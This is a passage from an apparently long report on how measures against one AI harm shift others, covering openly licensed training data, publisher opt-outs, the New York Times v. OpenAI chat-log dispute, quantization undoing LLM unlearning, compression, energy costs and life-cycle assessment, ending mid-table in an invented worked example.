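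The weak results on common sense may reflect gaps in the sources. Kandpal and colleagues note that the sources contain little from personal blogs or tutorials, or about hobbies and sports, and that one of the common-sense tests relies heavily on such topics. The text is also mainly English. People who write about their daily lives online rarely attach an open licence, while scientists, officials and programmers often do. A model trained on openly licensed text could therefore see less informal speech and less text in minority dialects, as would follow from Levendowski's argument.

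These experiments don't show whether avoiding copyrighted work made the models more biased. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning and programming, and none measures stereotypes or compares how well the models serve different groups. The small models would be ideal for measuring this because they differ only in their training data. Researchers could give the Common Pile and FineWeb models the same questions about stereotypes and the same passages in several dialects.

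The filtering may also have added some bias. The team used toxicity classifiers from the tools behind Dolma, and these were trained on modern online comments. As described earlier, a Dolma toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

The effects on privacy are mixed. An open licence gives permission to copy a text, but it doesn't show that the people described in it agreed to appear. The Common Pile draws on a collection of 40 million pages of American court decisions, which often name defendants, victims and witnesses. The team's rules replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but not names.

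A limited supply of text also encourages developers to reuse it. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team trained the second Comma model on roughly the same data twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. The team had removed near-duplicate documents partly because repetition increases memorization, so the extra passes could undo some of that protection. A memorized passage might even create a copyright problem, since many open licences require anyone who copies a work to credit its author, and language models can't reliably identify the sources of their output.

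Developers can publish openly licensed data, which is an advantage for both bias and privacy. Outsiders can then search the Common Pile for personal details or measure which groups are missing from it. They could not do this with the news articles used to train word2vec, because Google never released them.

Developers have since begun to fill the gap in other languages. German Commons, released in October 2025, contains about 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources. The dataset helps German speakers, but it is less than a tenth the size of the second Comma model's training data. Most languages have far less open text than German.

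### Licensed pictures

CommonCanvas, described by Gokaslan and colleagues in 2023, is an image generator trained on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences. Most of the pictures had no useful captions, so the team used another model to write them. People rated CommonCanvas's images about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger collection of web images. But the captioning model was trained partly on unlicensed web images and could have passed on stereotypes from them.

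The pictures came from the same Flickr collection that IBM used for Diversity in Faces. A dataset can therefore be safe under copyright law and still cause the kind of privacy dispute IBM faced.

Adobe says it trained its commercial generator, Firefly, on licensed stock photographs and public-domain works. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, because Adobe's stock library accepts them. A month earlier, Semafor had found that Firefly made the same historical errors as Google's Gemini, including Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Licensed training data evidently did not prevent those errors, but these cases don't show whether it makes a generator more biased. Testing that would require two models that differ only in where their training images came from.

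### Who opts out

Most developers still use web pages without an open licence, and some exclude only the sites that object. A site usually objects through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access, though compliance is voluntary. If careful publishers object more often than careless ones, excluding the sites that object could make the training data less reliable.

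In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) tested the first part of this idea. They read the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They also visited the sites while posing as two of Anthropic's crawlers, to see which refused to send their pages.

| Measure | Reputable news | Misinformation |
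|---|---|---|
| Bars at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuses pages to the crawler ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuses pages to the crawler Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in using robots.txt to bar AI crawlers has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler this way, compared with 4.6% of the misinformation sites. By May 2025, the figures in the same series were almost 60% and 9.2%. The two groups differ less in how often they actually block crawlers, so counting robots.txt files alone exaggerates the difference in what crawlers can reach.

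Of the sites that were still working, 3,299 were reputable and 672 (17%) were misinformation sites. If a developer dropped every site that barred any AI crawler, 1,391 reputable sites and 627 misinformation sites (31%) would remain.

That calculation counts sites, not pages, and covers only news. A developer can use a separate list to remove known misinformation sites, which would undo most of the shift while still respecting every opt-out. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data or models, so the effect on model output is still a prediction. False information is not the same as bias, although some misinformation sites may publish both.

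In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but excluding major publishers made them worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine. This suggests that opt-outs do little harm to models on average, but more in fields where a few publishers hold most of the good material.

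Opt-outs can make a dataset slightly more linguistically diverse. In the training data for Apertus, opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If English had made up 60% of the data beforehand, the share of other languages would have risen from 40% to 41%.

Large companies can make deals with publishers to replace some of the material they lose to opt-outs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists more than 20 publications among its partners, though a partnership does not necessarily include permission to train on a publication's work. Smaller developers have less to offer publishers, so opt-outs may widen the gap Levendowski described between large and small companies.

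### The ChatGPT conversations

Copyright enforcement can also threaten privacy directly. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. They want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their work, and the best evidence is what it has written to users, much of it in private conversations.

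On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence in a copyright case by keeping all the output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected publicly and in court, and its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. For more than four months, the order overrode one of ChatGPT's main privacy controls.

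The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations the publishers should see. OpenAI says that the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the *Times*, say in a court filing that they asked for a sample of 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later refused to hand over the full 20 million.

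A large random sample is useful because the publishers need to know how often copying happens, not just that it does. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 would probably contain only about two cases. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14% with 95% confidence. A sample of 120 million would narrow that margin to about 6%, but it would expose another 100 million conversations.

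OpenAI mainly argued that nearly all of these people had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says people trust ChatGPT with some of the most personal parts of their lives. In a letter to the judge, quoted by Willison (2025), the company warned that anyone who sued an AI firm could now demand tens of millions of conversations without limiting the request to relevant ones. It added that courts do not allow people suing Google to search through millions of unrelated Gmail accounts.

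Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the de-identified records in November 2025 and rejected its objection soon afterwards, finding the records relevant to the case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI says she also relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

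There were two main safeguards. OpenAI removed or masked names and other private information, and it restricted access so that the publishers could not copy or print material that was not directly relevant. Masking is imperfect, because someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may be recognizable without a name. But masking too much can make the conversations useless as evidence. The version that OpenAI delivered on December 15, 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on January 22, 2026.

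In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. They are useful to the publishers because later logs would understate how much the model could copy.

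On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that the company said it could not search its conversations for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so and held 78 million de-identified conversations. If that is true, some of the loss of privacy may have been avoidable, because OpenAI could have searched for the relevant conversations itself and handed over those, along with a smaller random sample to check the search.

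The publishers also complain that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the court told it to stop. OpenAI says it complied with the order to hand over the sample and describes the publishers' tactics as an invasion of privacy. Some of the lost records were chats that users had deleted or had asked ChatGPT not to save. Deleting those chats protects privacy, but it can count as destroying evidence once a lawsuit has begun. The publishers want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of records, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. Such a ruling could encourage other AI companies to keep more of what their users write.

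*News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the outlets' sanctions motion as an escalation in a case that could affect the future of the news industry. Judge Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for their arguments by July 17 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026).

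The court orders show that users lost some privacy protection, including control over their deleted chats, but they don't show how much harm followed. OpenAI's account of the case, updated in October 2026, does not mention anyone being identified from the sample. The wider claim that the case will expose millions of people's secrets is therefore still a prediction.

The main copyright question is also open. The US government sided with OpenAI in September 2026, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026), but the judge had not ruled on fair use by November 2, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). In a brief that Rijo also describes, the Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. It thinks training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them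 in answers probably was not. If the court agrees with the foundation, publishers in later cases will have less reason to examine training data and more reason to ask for users' conversations.

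## Whether saving energy undoes other protections

A publisher that wins a copyright case, or a person who asks for their data to be erased, may want a developer to remove material from a finished model. Retraining without the material is expensive, so developers often use unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. They also usually compress a model by quantizing it before release, to save memory and electricity. In 2024, researchers found that quantization can undo most of the unlearning. Compression has other side effects, some of them helpful. Several protections against other harms also use a lot of computing.

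### How rounding restores forgotten text

Four-bit quantization leaves each weight only 16 possible values. The simplest method rounds every weight in a block to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With four bits, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. If unlearning changes another weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both versions round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625. The two versions then round to about 0.519 and 0.488, so the change survives.

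Real changes are much smaller than this. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared a language model with 7 billion weights before and after unlearning. The weights had moved by an average of 0.00003, while the four-bit step was about 0.27. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value in both versions.

Developers keep the changes made during unlearning small because large ones damage the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that three common unlearning tests use learning rates (which set the size of each change) of 0.00001 or less. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003.

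They then measured what quantization does to a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. They gave the model the start of a passage and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the book. The original model scored 99.8. One unlearning method reduced this to 13.0, close to the 14.3 scored by a model retrained without the novels, so the removal looked complete. After four-bit quantization, the unlearned model's score rose to 75.6, about 89% of the 85.3 that the original model scored when quantized in the same way.

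Across all the unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the average share of unwanted knowledge remaining rose from 21% to 83% after four-bit quantization. Two four-bit quantization methods that are more sophisticated gave almost the same results on news articles. Eight-bit quantization did little harm, and the score for the novels stayed at 12.4.

Identical rounding may not explain everything. Mishra and Mehreen found that about 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value at eight bits, yet Zhang and colleagues found that eight-bit models still forgot. Perhaps the changes in the remaining 1% are enough to preserve the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues' eight-bit method may also have used finer rounding steps than Mishra and Mehreen assumed.

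Without unlearning, quantization reduced copying in the same experiments, from 99.8 to 85.3 for the novels and from 58.4 to 34.2 for news articles. Quantization therefore supports copyright protection in a model that still contains the material, but undermines it when the developer has tried to remove that material. Khan and Sohel (2026) point out in *DurableUn* that anyone who downloads an open model can quantize it with a single command and recover erased data without any training.

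### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

Zhang and colleagues proposed the first repair, SURE, which makes larger changes to fewer weights by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted text. On the novels, it lowered the four-bit copying score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for related knowledge the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

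Several teams have tried in 2026 to make unlearning survive rounding to four bits. QUAIL, Mishra and Mehreen's method, penalizes the model when its output scores for unwanted text stay too close to those of the original model. They conclude that this preserves forgetting at four bits, but their results on news articles don't support the claim. In the setting they recommend, the four-bit model scored 35.0 for copying, compared with 24.4 for the same unlearning method without the penalty and 36.2 for no unlearning. This may be because a large change in the output can come from many tiny changes to the weights, which rounding still erases.

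In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget in its rounded form. They also freeze the layers that matter more for other knowledge.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents MASC, an unlearning method designed mainly for speed that also holds up well under quantization. For each token of the unwanted text, MASC compares how likely the model is to produce that token with how likely it is to produce the top alternatives. It makes the original token less likely only where that token still dominates, and stops once enough tokens no longer do. On the Harry Potter novels, four-bit quantization barely changed the model's copying score (0.90 before and 0.87 after)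 and lowered its score for knowledge of the novels from 30.9 to 25.5.

The table compares four-bit models on the news articles. "Ordinary unlearning" is the method that failed on the novels.

| Four-bit model | Copying of removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Knowledge it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
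| Ordinary unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Rounding during unlearning | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| QUAIL | 35.0 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| MASC | 5.8 | 28.8 | not reported |

The QUAIL and MASC figures come from separate experiments, whose quantized originals scored 36.2 and 46.4 for copying, so small differences between rows mean little.

An ideal repair would match the retrained model. Rounding during unlearning comes close on the removed articles but loses some of the knowledge the model should keep. MASC's low scores are less impressive than they look, because quantization raised its copying score from 1.1 and its knowledge score from 19.4, and because the model had already lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep before quantization (the score fell from 54.9 to 23.1). On the novels, the model kept nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

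MASC also does little to hide whether the novels were in the training data. On a measure of how easily an outsider can tell, where 0 is ideal, its score moved only from −57 to −49. Di Gennaro and colleagues say that current methods of this kind should not be treated as reliable privacy guarantees. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports a better result on the same kind of measure, with a four-bit model's score moving from −25.7 to −5.9. The method freezes the original weights and puts all of the unlearning into a small add-on, which makes the changes large enough to survive rounding. MASC also uses an add-on, which may help to explain why its unlearning survives rounding too. *KUDA* (2026) tested another new method and found no consistent recovery of the unlearned material at four bits, though quantization made the model somewhat less useful.

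Khan and Sohel looked for a method that would keep accuracy on the forgotten questions at or below 5%, both before and after quantization, and accuracy on the questions the model should still answer at or above 50%. None of the seven existing methods did this in the main comparison. Khan and Sohel's own method met both limits on the forgotten questions, but it made the model forget nearly everything else too. Accuracy on the other questions was below 5%, compared with 51 to 54% for the existing methods that made the model forget successfully.

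The researchers describe this as a structural limit, but their results suggest that the three goals are hard to reach reliably, not incompatible. An existing method called SalUn, with its published settings, appears to have met all three conditions in one of three runs. It narrowly missed in the other two, with 5.5% and 5.6% on the forgotten questions after quantization. The experiments also used an add-on that stayed separate from the model. When the researchers merged the two before four-bit quantization, forgotten answers did not return in the same way.

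Most of these tests involved removing one small collection of text from a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. They provide little evidence of how well removal would work in the much larger models behind commercial chatbots, or for a developer who has to handle thousands of separate requests over several years.

### Copying and bias in compressed models

Compression can help privacy in a model that has not been through unlearning. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested three small models whose training data and memorized passages are public. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of passages it was known to have memorized and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The table shows how much memorized text and general ability remained after four-bit quantization, relative to the original model. General ability is the original's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the quantized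 model's.

| Number of weights | Copying that remained | General ability that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

All three models lost memorized passages faster than they lost ability. This synergy is too weak to count as a privacy protection, because the largest model still copied 72% as many passages as before. Sasi argues that the surviving share grows with model size, but three models with shares of 39%, 27% and 72% are weak evidence for that. The share also depends on the method, since two other four-bit methods reduced it to between 55% and 60% in the largest model, but also reduced that model's ability by about 9%. At eight bits, all three models still copied at least 97% as many passages as before.

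Earlier studies found larger privacy benefits because they measured whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. Sasi points out that knowing a document was in the data is very different from being able to reproduce it.

Pruning compresses a model by deleting weights or whole components that contribute little. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that it reduced both memorization and computation. But pruning could also make a model less accurate on rare cases, because Feldman's theorem implies that a model that memorizes less will make more mistakes on them. A developer would need to check a pruned model's accuracy for small groups before assuming that pruning benefits everyone.

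Quantization has mixed effects on bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of bias questions. Average bias scores changed significantly in only 11.4% of the comparisons, and they were as likely to improve as to get worse. But even where the average stayed the same, up to 21% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased.

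For example, a model might give 100 biased answers to 1,000 questions. After quantization, 60 of those might become unbiased, while 60 previously unbiased answers become biased. The total number of biased answers would still be 100, but 12% of all the answers would have switched.

Such switches don't necessarily make a model more biased, since an answer the model was unsure about could easily have gone the other way. These answers changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident ones rarely changed. The switches matter more if they affect some groups more than others, and Hua and colleagues found that bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. These are the extremes among many groups and models, so they are probably partly due to chance. Four-bit models changed their behaviour four to six times as often as eight-bit ones.

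*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Quantization generally did not widen differences in stereotyping between groups. But on BBQ questions that give too little information to justify an answer, it significantly increased religious bias, and it also increased gender bias in models not built for step-by-step reasoning. The effects varied unpredictably from model to model.

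### Do smaller models reduce several harms at once?

Supporters of smaller systems expect them to reduce several harms at once by using less power and memorizing less. The claim about power is fairly safe. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), training energy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights if the amount of data stays the same. In practice, developers often train small models on more text than their size suggests, which reduces the saving.

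The evidence on memorization is weaker than it first appears. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on questions about invented authors. They found that the score for repeating the original answers grew approximately as

score ∝ N^0.269,

where N is the number of weights. The exponent was 0.111 when they reworded the questions. A model 14 times as large therefore scored about twice as high on the original questions and a third higher on the reworded ones. But the largest model already scored about 0.43 on the original questions before it had seen any of the material, compared with 0.20 for the smallest. The score measures shared wording, and larger models may simply write answers that look more like the correct ones. Some of the apparent growth in memorization is probably general ability.

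The privacy advantage of small models also shrank after unlearning. With both methods the team tried, models of different sizes repeated similar amounts of the removed material, while larger models kept more of their other knowledge. A developer who expects many deletion requests may therefore gain little privacy by choosing a smaller model.

For bias, the claim seems wrong, or at least unreliable. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model did much worse than the larger one on BBQ. Hua and colleagues found that larger models were neither more nor less resistant to changes caused by quantization. A small model saves energy and probably copies less, but it may treat people less fairly.

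Eight-bit quantization is a safer way to save memory than four-bit quantization or a much smaller model. It halves the memory that a 16-bit model needs, and in these experiments it left unlearning, memorized passages and bias nearly unchanged. Four-bit quantization saves three quarters of the memory but causes most of the side effects.

### What protections cost in computing

Some protections use much more computing than the methods they replace. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 experiment, differentially private training took roughly 13 times as long as ordinary training. If the same ratio applied to the larger Apertus model, training it would use 65 gigawatt-hours instead of 5. That estimate is probably too high for current software, and time is only a rough guide to electricity use, because a processor waiting for data draws less power. Encryption in federated learning increases computing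 less, by a factor of two to three.

Retraining is the most certain way to remove data from a model. Bahi and colleagues cite estimates of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and 433 for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size. A developer who retrained the larger Apertus model every month to honour deletion requests would use about 60 gigawatt-hours a year.

Unlearning needs only a tiny fraction of this. MASC took 65 seconds on a single processor to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model with 7 billion weights, and the slowest method in the same comparison took 44 minutes. If the processor drew 700 watts, the two methods used about 0.013 and 0.5 kilowatt-hours. Unlearning therefore saves energy, but the removed data may come back. A developer could also collect deletion requests and leave the material out of the next planned model. This would use almost no extra energy,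 but people's data would stay in the old model until the new one replaced it.

Output filters use little computing per answer but run every time someone uses the model. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a filter with 8 billion weights that reads everything a 70-billion-weight model writes would add about 11% to the computing. This figure is estimated from the models' sizes, not measured. Electricity use could rise by less, since a filter can read a whole answer at once while the main model has to write it token by token.

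Because popular models answer so many requests, such small additions matter. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, cite estimates that use may account for more than 90% of all the computing for large language models. Suppose that it accounts for 90% and training for 10%. The three protections would then increase the total as follows:

| Protection | Calculation | Increase in total computing |
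|---|---|---|
| Output filter on every answer | 90% × 0.11 | about 10% |
| One complete retraining | 10% × 1 | 10% |
| Private training at 13 times the cost | 10% × 12 | 120% |

Running a filter on a heavily used model can therefore take as much energy as training the model a second time, though it takes much less when few people use the model.

The same estimate explains why developers are keen to use quantization. Most of the energy goes into running the model, and quantization reduces the computation this takes. The company therefore saves money on every answer, while a person whose removed data reappears gets none of that saving.

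### Carbon, water and hardware

Environmental measures can also shift harm from one environmental problem to another. Kim and colleagues give the usual formula for the carbon that a model emits in operation:

carbon = power × time × PUE × carbon intensity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, and it depends mostly on the local grid. The estimates for GPT-3 and BLOOM imply about 430 and 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, so moving a training run to a cleaner grid can reduce emissions far more than most changes to the model.

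The formula doesn't include water. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than cooling them with air alone. Power stations use water too, and Bahi and colleagues note that companies usually leave this out of their water figures. As an invented example, suppose a company needs 1 gigawatt-hour for computing, from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide and uses 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

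| | Evaporative cooling | Air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Carbon dioxide | 440 tonnes | 520 tonnes |
| Water used on site | 1.5 million litres | 0 |
| Water used by power stations | 2.2 million litres | 2.6 million litres |
| Total water | 3.7 million litres | 2.6 million litres |

Air cooling saves 1.1 million litres of water but emits 80 tonnes more carbon dioxide. A company that reported only the water used on site would overstate the saving as 1.5 million litres. The better option depends on location, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, while a litre of water matters much more where water is scarce. The supercomputer that trained Apertus largely avoids this trade-off by using hydropower and returning its cooling water to a lake, but few sites can do both.

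A similar conflict exists between using hardware and making it. Many of the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed found that operation causes most of AI's carbon emissions, whereas Bahi and colleagues call manufacturing a primary contributor that operational accounts mostly miss. The findings probably differ partly because the studies count different things. The grid also matters, because cleaner electricity reduces emissions from operation and so increases manufacturing's share.

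The grid also affects when replacing a machine makes sense. Suppose manufacturing a new server emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the server uses 10 megawatt-hours less electricity a year than an old one doing the same work. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the new server saves 4 tonnes a year and makes up for its manufacture in nine months. On a hydropower grid that emits 30 grams, it saves 0.3 tonnes a year and needs ten years. A company that has already switched to clean electricity should usually keep its machines longer. Even when replacement lowers total carbon emissions, the electricity saved does not undo the pollution from mining and chip-making.

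Quantization could reduce the manufacturing of processors, because a compressed model needs less memory and can run on fewer or older ones. This depends on companies buying fewer processors instead of running more models on the ones they have.

### Rebound effects

When answers become cheaper to produce, people may ask for more of them. If a measure reduces the electricity per answer by a share s, and the number of answers then grows by a share g, total electricity use is multiplied by (1 − s)(1 + g). For example, if quantization halves the electricity per answer and people ask for 60% more answers, the total falls to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of its earlier level, a saving of 20% rather than 50%. If the number of answers more than doubles, the total rises despite quantization.

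Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. The agency's latest projection is 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported in November. Electricity use would grow by about 16% a year. If the electricity needed for each task halved over the same period, people would have to run about four times as many tasks to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours.

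Schön and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that the company's total emissions had risen 29% since 2020, largely because it had expanded its AI infrastructure.

Rising totals don't prove a rebound effect, because demand might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains. Measuring the effect would require estimating how much people would have used AI at the old cost. There are still reasons to expect a large one. The agency says that delays in connecting data centres to the grid are limiting growth. A company that can't get more electricity but has customers waiting will probably use any saving to serve them, so its electricity use won't fall. Cheaper answers also make new products practical, such as AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. Bahi and colleagues estimate that agents can use ten times as much energy as a single answer, and sometimes far more.

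Rebound can also affect the other harms. In Sasi's test, four-bit quantization reduced the billion-weight model's copying to 72% of its earlier level. If a chatbot's rate of copying fell by the same proportion but its use doubled because it was cheaper to run, it would copy 44% more text in total.

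## How to test for shifted harms across the life cycle

If a chatbot becomes cheaper and people use it more, it can copy more text in total even if each answer copies less. A developer who tests only single answers will miss this increase. Life-cycle assessment can reveal such shifts. It has four steps: goal and scope, inventory, impact assessment and interpretation. A developer can include bias, privacy and copyright in each step, although these harms can't be summed the way carbon emissions can.

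### The four steps

To set the goal and scope, the analyst writes down which decision the assessment is for, which stages it covers, and what unit of service it uses to compare the options. For an image generator, a good unit is one picture that a customer keeps. Counting every picture generated would make a poor model look better than it is, because its customers have to generate more pictures to get one they keep.

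The choice of life-cycle stages can greatly change the result. Schön and colleagues report that training BLOOM emitted 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide counting only the electricity used for active computing, and 50.5 tonnes when idle machines and upstream sources are included. With four harms to test, the analyst must also specify whose interests count. Besides users, the model can affect people who may never use it, such as the people in the training photographs, the photographers and those who live near the data centre.

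For the inventory, the analyst lists everything that goes into the system and comes out of it, such as electricity, water and waste. Entries are comparable only if they cover the same things. Google reports that a typical text request to its Gemini app uses 0.26 millilitres of water, and the French company Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer. But Google counts only water used on site, while Mistral includes indirect use, so the figures can't be compared to tell which chatbot uses less.

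For the other harms, the inventory is mostly a record of the data. It should show how many pictures came from each source, under which licence and with whose consent, and how many pictures of each group were removed by each filter. Developers need to record this as they go, because it is hard to reconstruct from a finished dataset.

Impact assessment turns the inventory into effects. For climate change, the analyst multiplies the amount of each gas by a factor for how strongly it warms the planet:

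total impact = Σ (amount of each gas × its factor).

Over a century, a tonne of methane causes about as much warming as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A project that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 tonnes of methane therefore has an impact of 1,000 + 2 × 28 = 1,056 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Bias, privacy and copyright harms have no such conversion factors, so the developer has to measure each one directly, for example by counting how often an attacker can extract a real person's details.

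Interpretation means checking whether the conclusion still holds when the assumptions change. If model A does better on one bias test and model B does better on another equally good test, the developer can't say which is fairer. The analyst may then have to return to an earlier step, for instance to include a group the first tests left out.

### Where the analogy fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so an analyst can add up tonnes from chip factories and data centres. Violations of people's rights have no such common unit. A model that revealed the addresses of 10 people hiding from violent former partners would do far more harm than one that revealed the addresses of 100 shops.

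The harms also fall on different people. If a developer copies an illustrator's work and the model then draws dark-skinned faces better, the improvement helps other people but does not compensate the illustrator. As with the airbags, adding the harms into one total would hide who bears them.

Total environmental impact usually grows with use, since twice as many answers need roughly twice the electricity. Privacy harm is less closely tied to use. Revealing an address a second time may add little harm, while a memorized photograph puts someone at risk even if nobody has extracted it yet.

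Carbon emissions are easier to add up than most other environmental impacts. No physical law determines how many litres of scarce water are equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. ISO 14040 therefore states that there is no scientific basis for reducing an assessment to a single score, and ISO 14044 forbids weighted totals in public claims that one product is better than a competitor's. A developer who records the four harms in separate columns follows the same rule.

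### Stages and harms

The table lists what a developer should check at each stage.

| Stage | Bias | Privacy | Copyright | Environmental impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Mining, chip-making, water and toxic waste |
| Data collection | Missing or stereotyped groups | Personal data taken without consent | Unlicensed works and ignored opt-outs | Downloading and storage |
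| Filtering | Share of each group removed | Names and medical details missed | False or misread licences | Computing for classifiers and captions |
| Training | Accuracy on rare groups | Memorized records | Memorized works | Electricity and cooling water |
| Fine-tuning | New stereotypes and uneven refusals | Personal data in the new examples | Licences of the new examples | Trial runs as well as the final run |
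| Compression | New errors for small groups | Return of unlearned records | Return of unlearned works | Energy saved per answer |
| Deployment | Guardrails that block some groups more | Stored conversations | Output filters that miss close copies | Extra computing for guardrails |
| Use | Stereotypes and unequal quality | Leaks to other users | Copies in answers | Energy per answer and number of answers |
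| Retirement | Groups that the replacement serves worse | Surviving logs and copies of the weights | Surviving copies of the weights | Electronic waste |

A developer planning a mitigation can first check the other three harms at the stage where it acts, and then check every later stage. For example, a content filter acts before training, but its effect on women may become visible only in the generated images.

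Some effects also occur at earlier stages. If a stronger output filter needs more processors, it increases the impact of hardware manufacturing. The last row matters too, because recycling recovers less than you would expect from the usual figures. Schön and colleagues cite an EU waste handler that reuses or recycles 81% of the mass of the servers it collects. This is probably mostly bulk material, since recovering the critical raw materials often costs more than they are worth.

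### A worked choice

Suppose a company is building an image generator and wants it to produce very few sexual images. It has three options:

- a strict filter that removes anything suspicious from web images;
- a narrow filter, followed by reweighting to restore the balance of the remaining images;
- licensed stock photographs, which the seller has already screened.

The company adjusts the versions until they all produce sexual images at the same low rate, to compare their side effects fairly. It then quantizes each model to eight bits and to four bits, which gives six candidates. The numbers in this example are invented, and lower is better in every column.

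| Version | Gap in picture quality between groups, in points | Recognizable private people per 100,000 test prompts | Unlicensed copies per 100,000 test prompts | Electricity per picture kept, in watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, 8-bit | 14 | 60 | 300 | 7.0 |
| Strict filter, 4-bit | 17 | 50 | 250 | 5.9 |
| Narrow filter, 8-bit | 7 | 50 | 280 | 6.0 |
| Narrow filter, 4-bit | 9 | 40 | 220 | 5.3 |
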